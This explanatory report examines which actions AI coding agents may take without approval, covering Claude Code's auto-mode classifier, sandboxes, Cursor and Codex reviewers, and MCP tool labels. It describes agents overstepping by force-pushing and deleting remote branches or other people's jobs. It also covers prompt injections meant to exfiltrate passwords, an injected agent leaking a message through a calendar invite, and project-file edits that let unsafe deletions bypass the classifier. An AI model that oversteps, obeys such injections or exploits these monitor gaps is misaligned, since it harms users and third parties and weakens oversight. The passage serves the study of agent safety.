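# Local and outside effects: which actions may an AI agent take without approval?

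## The rule that local actions need no approval

An AI coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads files, edits them and runs commands on a computer, using the results to choose its next step. Some of these actions can do damage, so the makers of such agents require a person or a program to approve them before they run. Requiring approval for every action makes the agent slow and its user impatient. A common compromise lets the agent act freely as long as the effects stay on the user's own machine, but requires approval for actions that reach other people, their data or their systems.

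A developer might ask an agent to fix a bug in a login page. The developer starts the agent in a working directory, a folder that normally holds one project. Everything the agent does there is a tool call. The model requests an action, such as reading a file or replacing some lines, and the program around the model carries it out and returns the result. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, part of the AI company's manual for its coding agent, gives a nearly identical example, in which the agent searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, runs the tests to check the fix, and commits the changes if the user asks.

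The agent runs the tests with a shell command, a line of text that the operating system's command interpreter executes as if the user had typed it. The shell is the agent's broadest tool because a shell command can start any program on the machine.

Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files. According to Git's own introduction, a commit is a snapshot that Git saves in a database on the local disk. This needs no network, so a developer can commit on an aeroplane and upload later. Uploading takes a separate command, push, which copies commits to a remote repository, typically on a server that colleagues share. But Git's *Working with Remotes* explains that a "remote" repository can be on the same machine, because the word means only that it is elsewhere. So you can't tell from the command's name alone whether a push reaches outside the machine.

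Each step looks local. Reading changes nothing, editing changes files in the project, the tests run on the developer's laptop, and the commit adds a record to a database on that laptop. No colleague sees any of it until somebody pushes the commit.

Anthropic publishes a rule for such cases in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, under the heading "Balancing autonomy and safety". The rule is a sample text for developers to add to an agent's instructions. It encourages the model to take "local, reversible actions like editing files or running tests", and to ask the user before actions that are hard to reverse, affect shared systems or could be destructive. Three lists of examples follow:

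- destructive operations, such as deleting files or branches and dropping database tables;
- operations that are hard to reverse, such as a forced push (which overwrites history on the remote repository) or a hard reset (which throws away uncommitted work);
- operations visible to others, such as pushing code, commenting on a colleague's proposed change, sending messages or modifying shared infrastructure.

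Anthropic wrote the sample for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which without guidance might delete files, force-push or post to an external service. The sample only advises the model. Anthropic says that a neighbouring sample on payments "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and recommends that a person approve each call to any tool that can move money. In a sandbox, by contrast, the operating system or a container enforces limits on which files and networks a program can reach, whatever the model tries.

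### Place and reversibility

The sample text combines two tests that people easily confuse. The first is whether the action affects anything beyond this machine, and the second is whether someone can undo its effects.

An agent that deletes the only copy of a local file changes nobody else's system, but the deletion can't be reversed. The opposite case is a draft pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a shared project. It has an outside effect because colleagues can see it as soon as it is open, yet the developer can withdraw it a minute later. If the draft contained a password, however, withdrawing it doesn't help with a colleague who has already read it, and outside disclosures like this usually can't be undone.

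Anthropic's examples of actions an agent should ask about first include several that are entirely local, such as deleting a file or doing a hard reset. A rule that allows any action with "no effect beyond my machine" is therefore looser than Anthropic's published rule, which requires an action to be both local and reversible to go ahead without approval.

Treating local actions as reversible has a practical basis, because the tools for undoing changes are mostly on the user's side. Claude Code copies a file's contents before editing it so that the user can rewind, but Anthropic notes that actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems can't be checkpointed this way. Even on the user's own machine, some actions can't be rewound. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, rewinding does not undo what a shell command did to a file unless the agent had already used its editing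 tools on that file in the same conversation. The same change to the same file can therefore be reversible or not depending on which tool made it. Similarly, work in Git is easy to lose until it is committed, after which it is very hard to lose.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, guidance for a newer model, drops the word "local" from the corresponding samples. The agent is to pause for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. A companion text for unattended runs lets it proceed with reversible actions that follow from the original request. The older wording would have required an agent to ask before commenting on a colleague's pull request. Read literally, the newer wording would let it comment without asking if the task called for the comment and someone could delete it afterwards.

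The criteria should include scope, meaning whether an action fits the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Every edit was local, and presumably the user could have reverted all of them. In the survey, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, nearly as many as the 69.2% who were less likely to let an agent delete files. Respondents also cared about where an agent could act, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access that had clear bounds.

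### The case for leaving local actions ungated

The best argument for the rule is that after enough approval prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. When Claude Code asks before each command and edit, users accept 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The 93% acceptance rate does not by itself prove inattention, because a careful reader would also accept nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. Most probably are harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed almost a million tool calls made through Anthropic's programming interface and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A Claude model classified the calls, about half of which came from software engineering. Whether or not users read the prompts carefully, the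 prompts do little good, because people who are asked mostly about trivial actions learn to say yes.

Two surveys suggest that many people approve agents' requests without reading them carefully. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said that they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said that they had grown less careful over time, and 20.6% said that they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, and the difference from everyone else was not statistically significant. Both surveys rely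 on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, which, if anything, probably overstate how careful they are.

User review can also fail through no fault of the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and filesystems, links user review to 105 of the 290 reports it covers. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, because prompts show a command but not what it will do to files. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

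If users have limited attention, it makes sense to use it where mistakes do the most harm. Local edits need less attention up front because users can check them better later. Anthropic gives this reason for its design of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model screens most other actions but edits inside the project run unscreened because the user can review them through version control. Reviewing the finished work in a diff, the line-by-line record of what changed, makes more sense than judging forty separate requests to edit forty files. The extreme alternatives are unattractive. A strict sandbox is safe, but each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Turning off all prompts gives no protection.

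Many developers seem to have arrived at a similar rule on their own. Three of the interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* relaxed when the agent worked in a controlled environment. They let it act freely inside the workspace and required approval only for actions that reached outside it. Anthropic found in its usage data that experienced users of Claude Code had made a related shift, from approving steps to watching the work. New users let everything run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

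This case has two weak points. The first is that later review covers only what ends up in the files. Wu and colleagues point out that a command that deletes data elsewhere, or a read that exposes a password, can leave no trace in the diff, and only 20% of their respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The second is the assumption that people who see fewer prompts will review the remaining ones more carefully. Of the seven kinds of action in the survey, developers most often approved access to the internet, external services or connected tools without close review (36%), and the rule still requires approval for this kind of action. Perhaps people would read these prompts more closely if there were fewer of them, but the survey can't establish that because it compares people with different habits, not the same people before and after a change.

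### Two readings of "local"

Suppose the developer accepts the rule and the agent commits its fix. On the direct reading, an action is local if it touches nothing outside the machine when it runs, so the commit is local. On the causal reading, an action is local only if nothing outside the machine ever changes because of it. The commit no longer counts as local once someone pushes it and the repaired login page reaches customers. The fix was always meant to reach them, since a bug fix that never affected anyone would be pointless.

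The direct reading has the advantage that a program can check it. A sandbox, for example, can block a network connection when the agent attempts one. No program can check the causal reading at that point, because the answer depends on what colleagues, build servers and the developer do later. But the direct reading is not quite what users care about. Someone who lets an agent work without approval because "it stays on my machine" expects the work to have no effects elsewhere. Computer security has a related distinction between permission, which is what a program may do directly, and authority, which is everything it can bring about.

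Taken literally, though, the causal reading would rule out everything. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) met this problem in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, where they tried to make even a very powerful AI safe, whatever its goal, by keeping its effects on the world small. The AI would maximise U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. To define R, they compared the world in which someone had switched the AI on, X, with the world in which it had stayed off, ¬X. These worlds always differ, because any action or inaction shifts some particles, and the differences grow with time. An AI that serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast might swing a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein concluded that the aim should be "no important impact", and that someone has to decide what is important.

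One of their proposals is to choose a very large set of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to treat two worlds as equivalent if all the variables agree. R is then the largest gap between P(V | X) and P(V | ¬X) over all combinations of values V. The set must exclude variables such as the AI's own electricity consumption, which differs whenever the AI is on. Under too strict a standard, the AI may have no option between doing nothing and having a large impact, because people may notice and discuss the mere fact that it did something. Naiff and Goel (2023), reviewing the later proposals in *Low-impact agency*, still found the idea hard to formalise.

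Whoever writes the rule for a coding agent on a laptop faces the same choice. If the model runs on a company's servers, the contents of every file it reads leave the machine, and some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed worried about where their code went. The rule leaves out this effect on the assumption that the user accepted it by choosing the product. Other effects are harder to leave out. Armstrong and Levinstein excused the breakfast because nobody could have predicted its result, and they proposed counting only foreseeable changes. If a colleague is going to push a commit on Friday, its outside effects are foreseeable, so they would count.

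## How Claude Code decides which actions run without review

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, does most of the approving that a person would otherwise do. Anthropic first offered the mode as an opt-in preview. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the mode as a safer alternative to switching off all approval prompts, which some developers did so that they could start a large task and walk away. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in an edition checked against the software on 12 November, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The few exceptions include runs started by a script.

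### Three routes for an action

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. The first is actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, and the second is edits to files inside the project folder. Both run immediately. The classifier reviews the third tier, which is everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external services, changes to files elsewhere on the disk, and starting other agents.

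When the agent fixes the broken login page, it reads and edits the files without review. Running the tests and committing the fix are just as local, but both are shell commands, so the classifier normally checks each one first, as it does a later push. Whether an action is reviewed therefore depends on the tool as well as on where the action takes effect. A call to the editing tool contains the file's name and the new text, which a shell command may not show.

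Auto mode applies the user's own rules before the tiers. These rules can tell Claude Code always to allow, refuse or ask about a given command. Auto mode suspends the broadest allowances, such as one for every Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier. Narrow allowances stay in force, so if the user has allowed the exact command that runs the project's tests, the classifier never reviews it.

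Anthropic's documentation lists exceptions to both unreviewed tiers. Some files control what other programs do, such as those in Git's internal folder, shell start-up files and the agent's own settings. Edits to these protected paths generally go to the classifier, even inside the project. The agent can read more widely than it can edit, but the first time it tries to read a file outside the project folder, Claude Code asks the user, who can then allow such reads permanently.

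### How the classifier reaches a verdict

The classifier works mainly from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't cause a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls because they can contain hostile text, such as instructions planted in a file or web page for an agent to follow (a prompt injection). An agent might read a file with instructions to send the project's passwords to some web address, and then try to do so. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the tool call that would send the passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block the call.

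If the user never named job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list of jobs or made it up, because it doesn't see tool results. When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results as well, it did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested. Later versions add some context from outside the conversation, such as the project's instruction file and, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, a report on whether any such work exists.

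The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the classifier flags an action, it runs again with the same prompt, except that the final instruction is now to reason before deciding. If it flags the action again, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

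The classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it would actually do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents, which are in the earlier tool call. It doesn't have the contents of a script that was already in the project.

### What counts as inside

Several of the classifier's rules concern data or actions that go somewhere "external", and the "environment" setting defines what counts as external. By default, only the working directory and the remote repositories already configured for it are trusted. A company's other repositories and its cloud storage are external until someone lists them in the setting. A remote that the agent adds during the session doesn't count as trusted, so the agent can't expand the set of trusted destinations by itself.

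Entries are written in ordinary prose, like a description of the company's systems for a new engineer. Auto mode ignores entries in the project's own settings files, because otherwise a downloaded project could list its author's server as trusted. Listing a service lets the agent send data there, but the rules against destroying things on that service still apply.

This trust boundary, the line between what the classifier treats as inside and what it treats as external, does not follow the edge of the machine. A Git server on another continent can be inside it. Even for actions whose effects stay on the laptop, the rules distinguish between those that run and those that don't:

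| | Runs by default | Blocked by default |
|---|---|---|
| **On the machine** | Editing project files; reading files; ordinary file operations in the working directory | Installing scheduled jobs or login keys; changing the agent's own permissions; a hard reset that would discard uncommitted work; irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session |
| **Beyond the machine** | Read-only web requests; installing packages that the project already declares; pushing to the project's own repository; opening a pull request that matches the user's request | Force-pushing; deploying to production; sending sensitive data to an external address; merging a pull request that no person has approved |

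The examples of scheduled jobs, login keys and permissions come from Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode, and the others come from its documentation as of late November 2026. A scheduled job or a login key can be a single local file that the user could delete, but the job keeps running after the session ends, and the key lets its holder log in later. Changing the agent's permissions is also local, but it weakens the check on every later action.

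Claude Code's rules on pushes have loosened. The engineering account exempted only pushes to the session's own working branch, and listed pushing directly to the main branch as an example of bypassing review. The current documentation allows pushes to any branch of the repository, including the default branch that colleagues normally build on. Pushes to branches with names like "production" are judged separately, and the classifier still checks what a push contains. By contrast, Anthropic's sample instructions for Claude Opus 4.6 told the agent to ask before pushing any code.

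The user can clear the block on most dangerous actions by naming the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. A hard rule blocks exfiltration (sending private data to an unapproved place), and no user request can lift it.

### Errors about consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless work. The second was 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped and either an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration, such as posting sensitive data to a website or pushing code to an untrusted repository. Many of these attempts were disguised.

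| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 cases, so a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 30% would fit the result.

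In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR", which does not mention force-pushing. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering later actions too. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

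Two incidents from Anthropic's internal log show why consent is hard to judge. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote repository, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on the laptop. In the other, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to somebody else. Both users had asked for the type of action the agent attempted, but it was unclear which branches or job they meant. The remote effects were a good reason to stop and check, but the agent could not have identified the right targets from that fact alone. The same problem can arise with local effects, since an agent can just as easily delete the wrong folder on the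 user's own disk.

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval, using 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor had recruited for what they understood to be a coding study. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the study probably understates how careful developers are with their own code. It also left out ambiguous requests, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

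Anthropic also regraded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, an action the user had not explicitly requested did serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode was optional then, and the people who chose it may have used it for less risky work. The grading scale also incorporates part of the local rule, because a fully reversible action confined to the workspace scores zero.

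### Project edits that skip the classifier

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026 on requests with unclear limits. They wrote 128 prompts for four maintenance tasks: deleting stale Git branches, cancelling stale jobs on a cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting old files from cloud storage. The prompts varied in how explicit the instruction was, how many items it might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each prompt, they listed in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to change and which it had to leave alone. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. Claude Opus judged each action against the list, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

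The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe ones (81.0%). The classifier did not review 51 of these because they were edits in the project folder. Of the 160 actions it did review, it let through 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely to only 32.8%, from 29.7% when the same agent ran without any checks.

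Ji and colleagues point out that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Their prompts deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, and everyday work rarely makes them so easy to confuse. Still, two of the tasks closely resemble the incidents with the branches and the cancelled job, which Anthropic presents as cases that auto mode would block. In the test, auto mode let through 17 of 22 unsafe actions in the branch task and 17 of 32 in the job task.

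A weakness of the tiers is that edits to project files skip review even when they have the same effect as a command that would be reviewed. Each container had files in the project folder that recorded the state of the simulated system, such as a list of the objects in cloud storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the list instead. In the storage task, auto mode let through 78 of 84 unsafe actions, and 49 of the 78 were such edits. Similarly, a command to cancel the wrong job went to the classifier, which could block it, but removing the same job from the file needed no review. Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to evade the check; it used whatever tool was available.

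How much this matters outside the benchmark depends on what the files do. In the benchmark, editing the list counted as deleting the object, but in an ordinary project it would change only the list. Some teams, however, manage their servers through configuration files in a project, and other programs change the servers to match. Reviewing such an edit in version control helps only if the user does it before the other program acts on the file. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since April, but as of late November, edits in the working directory still skipped it unless they touched a protected path.

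### Judging actions or limiting their reach

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, combines a classifier with a sandbox. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes its Auto-review mode, the recommended default since 29 May 2026. Commands on the user's allowlist run at once. Other shell commands run in a sandbox if they can work within its file and network limits. The classifier reviews calls that can't use the sandbox, such as a command that must write outside the workspace.

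Cursor's classifier can open files on the user's machine before it decides whether to block an action. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the safety of a command to run a Python script can depend on what the script contains. Anthropic's classifier usually has to judge such a command without seeing the script, unless the agent wrote it during the session. It therefore avoids exposure to hostile text in files, which Cursor's classifier has to withstand. Gomes and McPeak report that their classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These rates suggest that Cursor's mode is convenient, but they don't show that it is safer than Anthropic's, because they don't include the share of unsafe actions that the classifier allows.

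Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies first on limits to what it can reach. As of mid-2026, its default setup turns off network access and uses the operating system to confine the agent, typically to the current workspace. Codex does not evaluate each action within those limits. When it needs to go beyond them, it requests approval, by default from the user.

Since April 2026, a separate reviewer agent can answer these requests instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an alternative to both frequent human approval and unrestricted access. (Cursor's mode has the same name.) OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, stresses that the reviewer does not enlarge the sandbox. If too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox's limits before teaching the reviewer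 to approve more. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's network policy for its own staff lets Codex reach expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A sandbox can block an action without anyone having to understand it. If a command can't open a network connection, it can't send a file over the network, even if the agent has misread the request or is following planted instructions. But if the sandbox lets the agent write to the workspace, the agent can still damage the files there. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built a rival to auto mode, note in *Shall We Approve?* that most of the harms in their tests would never reach Codex's reviewer, because they happen inside the workspace. Cursor partly addresses this with a separate protection that stops the agent from deleting files automatically.

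A classifier can make distinctions that a sandbox can't. Two pushes to the same server need the same network access, but one may contain the login fix and the other a customer list. The classifier can allow the first and block the second. It can also stop a destructive command that affects only the laptop. But it can be wrong each time it judges an action, so Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn off all checks, and advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

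One test compared the products, though it covered only prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its reviewer on. With the protections off, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap between the products came from the models. Codex's protections still appear to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

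Claude Code users can also combine the two approaches by turning on the sandbox in auto mode. Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default, so the agent must list any hosts a command needs. The classifier reviews the list together with the command, and access to the approved hosts lasts only for that command. Even if the classifier wrongly approves a host, the command still can't connect to any host that isn't on the list.

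## Labels that say whether a tool reaches outside

Classifiers and sandboxes work best on commands that run on the user's own machine. When another program provides a tool, the agent receives only the tool's name, a description and the arguments it accepts. An issue tracker's tool, for example, does its work on the tracker's server, which the developer's sandbox can't control. The program that runs the agent still has to decide whether to ask for approval before calling the tool. One solution is for the tool's supplier to label it with the kinds of effect it can have.

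The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The client, the program that runs the agent, fetches the server's list of tools and calls a tool when the model outputs a request for it. The server may run on the developer's laptop or on a remote computer.

### Four hints and their defaults

Since March 2025, Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have been able to attach four true-or-false labels to each tool. The protocol's maintainers, who reviewed the labels in a March 2026 post, call them hints.

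| Hint | What it tells the client | Value to assume if missing | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something and not only add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
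| openWorldHint | It deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a client should treat an unlabelled tool as the worst case, one that changes things, may destroy them, can't safely be repeated and reaches outside. But the labels are optional, many servers omit them, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The last hint comes closest to a label for outside effects. The Model Context Protocol documentation for C# programmers gives web search as an example of an open tool and memory access as a closed one. For tools that fall between these, the label depends on where the server runs. Suppose a tool searches a company's internal documents. If its server runs on the developer's laptop, the documents are outside the machine and so count as external. If the server runs inside the company network, its author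 may treat the whole network as the tool's closed domain. The maintainers accept both meanings of "external", so a developer can't assume that a tool labeled "closed" stays on the laptop.

Software built on the protocol has the same ambiguity. A toolkit from Nuxt describes a closed tool as one that operates only on "local/internal data", which could mean data on the machine or within the company. PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations*, the manual for another framework, describes a function that guesses the hints from a tool's name and treats words such as "local", "memory" and "session" as signs of a closed tool. The function would label a tool with "session" in its name as closed even if the tool stored its sessions on a remote server.

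The openWorldHint label also doesn't distinguish between affecting the outside world and receiving information from it. A web search changes nothing on the sites it finds, but it counts as open partly because the results may contain hostile text. The same search can also be labelled read-only, even though it sends the user's query to another company. A client that skips confirmation for every read-only tool can therefore allow actions that have effects beyond the user's machine.

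### Whether to believe the label

During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server. Whoever runs a malicious server has the most reason to mislabel its tools, and could label a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files.

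As a compromise, the specification treats every label as a hint. Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. The Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, in its TypeScript reference, is stricter and states that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from untrusted servers.

The maintainers summarise their position as "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." If a proposed label is useful only when it is true, they want the guarantee to come from elsewhere, such as the system that grants access or the environment where the tool runs. Someone who must be sure that a tool can't send data out needs network controls or a sandbox.

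This answers the enforcement question well, but it treats all false labels alike. A false read-only label can remove a confirmation the user needed, while a false destructive label only adds one unnecessary prompt. A client could therefore ask for confirmation when an untrusted server labels a tool destructive, but ignore the server's read-only labels.

Most clients assume that a user trusts any server they install, and make no finer distinction. As of March 2026, none showed the labels in its approval prompts. The labels are more useful to a company that runs its own servers. It can use them in a policy that, for example, blocks open-world tools once the agent has read private data. Such a policy addresses the danger of combining private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate outward, which a label on a single tool can't describe. Five proposals for further labels were open in March,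 including one for secrets and one for unsafe output. The group that discusses these proposals can only recommend changes, according to its Model Context Protocol charter.

A client could also label tools itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a Claude model label tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. One label, externality, recorded whether a tool affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. Three people independently labelled 120 tools and agreed closely on externality (κ = 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model matched their consensus on this label 86.9% of the time on the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the rate for ordinary tools may be higher.

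The errors were partly random. Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different externality labels on different runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time. In a simulation of rules that forbade one type of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools the rules should have stopped. This method still depends on the server's honesty, because the server writes the descriptions the model reads.

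### Two earlier labels

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request web pages, has long had a label of this kind. Its current standard, RFC 9110 (2022), calls a request method "safe" if the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, and POST, which submits data, is not. The server may still do more than the client asked, such as logging the request or charging an advertiser for a click on an ad. The standard allows this because the client did not request the extra effect and so isn't responsible for it.

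HTTP thus avoids the problem of dishonest servers, because it defines safety by what the client requests. This definition settles who is responsible for a side effect, but the client still can't tell whether one will occur, which is what an agent's user usually wants to know.

OpenAI built on this convention in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people could configure and connect to outside services. A developer could mark each operation of a service as consequential or not. ChatGPT had to ask the user before every consequential operation. When it asked about any other operation, it also offered a button to always allow it. If the developer didn't mark an operation, ChatGPT treated GET requests as not consequential and all other requests as consequential. This default was sensible for services that followed the HTTP convention, but a service could ignore the convention.

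### One tool, several answers

An honest label can still be wrong for a particular call. A calendar tool affects only the user when it reserves an hour for them, but it sends an invitation if the event has a guest. The shell is the extreme case because it can start any program. An honest label for it would need the most cautious answer to all four of MCP's questions, so the label would be the same whether the agent was running the tests or pushing to the main branch.

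Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, works out the answer for each call. The paper presents a scale for grading the harm that an attacked agent has done:

- L0: no harmful effect;
- L1: an attempt that a control blocked;
- L2: a reversible effect on the current user only;
- L3: an irreversible effect on the current user only;
- L4: an effect on another party, an external address or shared state;
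- L5: an expansion of privilege, such as giving someone lasting access to a file;
- L6: a chain of harmful actions that become more severe.

Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, a calendar and a cloud drive. Ten of its 24 office tools can change something. Whether a change is reversible depends only on the tool, but for several tools the scope depends on the call. Creating a calendar event is L2 if the user is the only participant and L4 if an outsider is invited. The arguments for rescheduling or cancelling an event contain only its identifier, so the grading program has to look up who was invited.

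A defence that relies on the tool alone can remove the obvious outward channel and leave others open. In one of the experiments, an agent running on GPT-4o mini received tool data containing a prompt injection, with instructions to carry out an attacker's task. Without a defence, 40% of the attacks succeeded by AgentDojo's measure. With a filter that removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, the measured rate fell to zero. But in one of the 55 filtered runs, the agent passed on the attacker's message by inviting the attacker to a calendar event. AgentDojo checked only for an email, so it recorded the attack as a failure. A single run can't establish how often this happens.

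### Where published schemes draw the line

On Owiredu-Ashley's scale, deleting a file from the user's cloud drive is a local effect, even though the drive is on someone else's servers. Effects on anything that belongs to the user count as local, wherever it is stored. Yan's externality label makes much the same distinction. A separate label covers sensitive data, because reading a bank record may affect nobody else but still exposes financial information.

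*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for personal agents from the appliance maker Midea. It calls a tool internal if the tool comes with the framework and works within the agent's own scope, as memory search does. Internal tools run without approval. File operations, calls to outside services and any MCP server the user has installed count as external, and by default each call to an external tool needs the user's consent. However, one of the built-in tools that run without approval delivers outgoing messages. This doesn't fit the stated reason for exempting internal tools, that they can't affect systems outside the agent's scope, although the messages may go mostly to the user's own chat.

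UT Austin's course slides *Authorization you build* sort actions into five tiers by where they take effect and whether they can be reversed, on the principle that "The boundary follows impact, not implementation difficulty." Observing runs automatically, as do reversible local actions such as editing files and running tests. Reversible changes to something shared, such as a draft pull request, require only a notification. Emails, grades and deployments require a person to approve the exact action. Destructive or irreversible actions, the top tier, require two people or an emergency override, with no exception for local data.

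Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, leaves the choice to a contract. Chen proposes to insure agents action by action, with a charge that the system calculates before each action runs. The contract lists the parts of the world that count as external, such as financial ledgers, persistent databases, messages to third parties, security permissions and production systems. Let E′ be the state of the listed parts at the next step. An action a has a side effect if it changes the probabilities of E′:

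P(E′ | do(a)) ≠ P(E′ | do nothing)

The agent must also be unable to undo the change freely and immediately by itself, within the contract's time and cost limits.

In Chen's scheme, as with Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, someone has to decide what matters, and the contract records that decision. A database on the developer's laptop is external if the contract lists it. The definition covers only effects at the next step. Committing the login fix changes nothing outside the laptop at that step, so even if a colleague is certain to push it on Friday, the commit carries no charge unless the contract lists the local repository.

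The charge compares the action with a safe default that the contract fixes in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email:

c(a) = ρ(L | do(a)) − ρ(L | do(a⁰))

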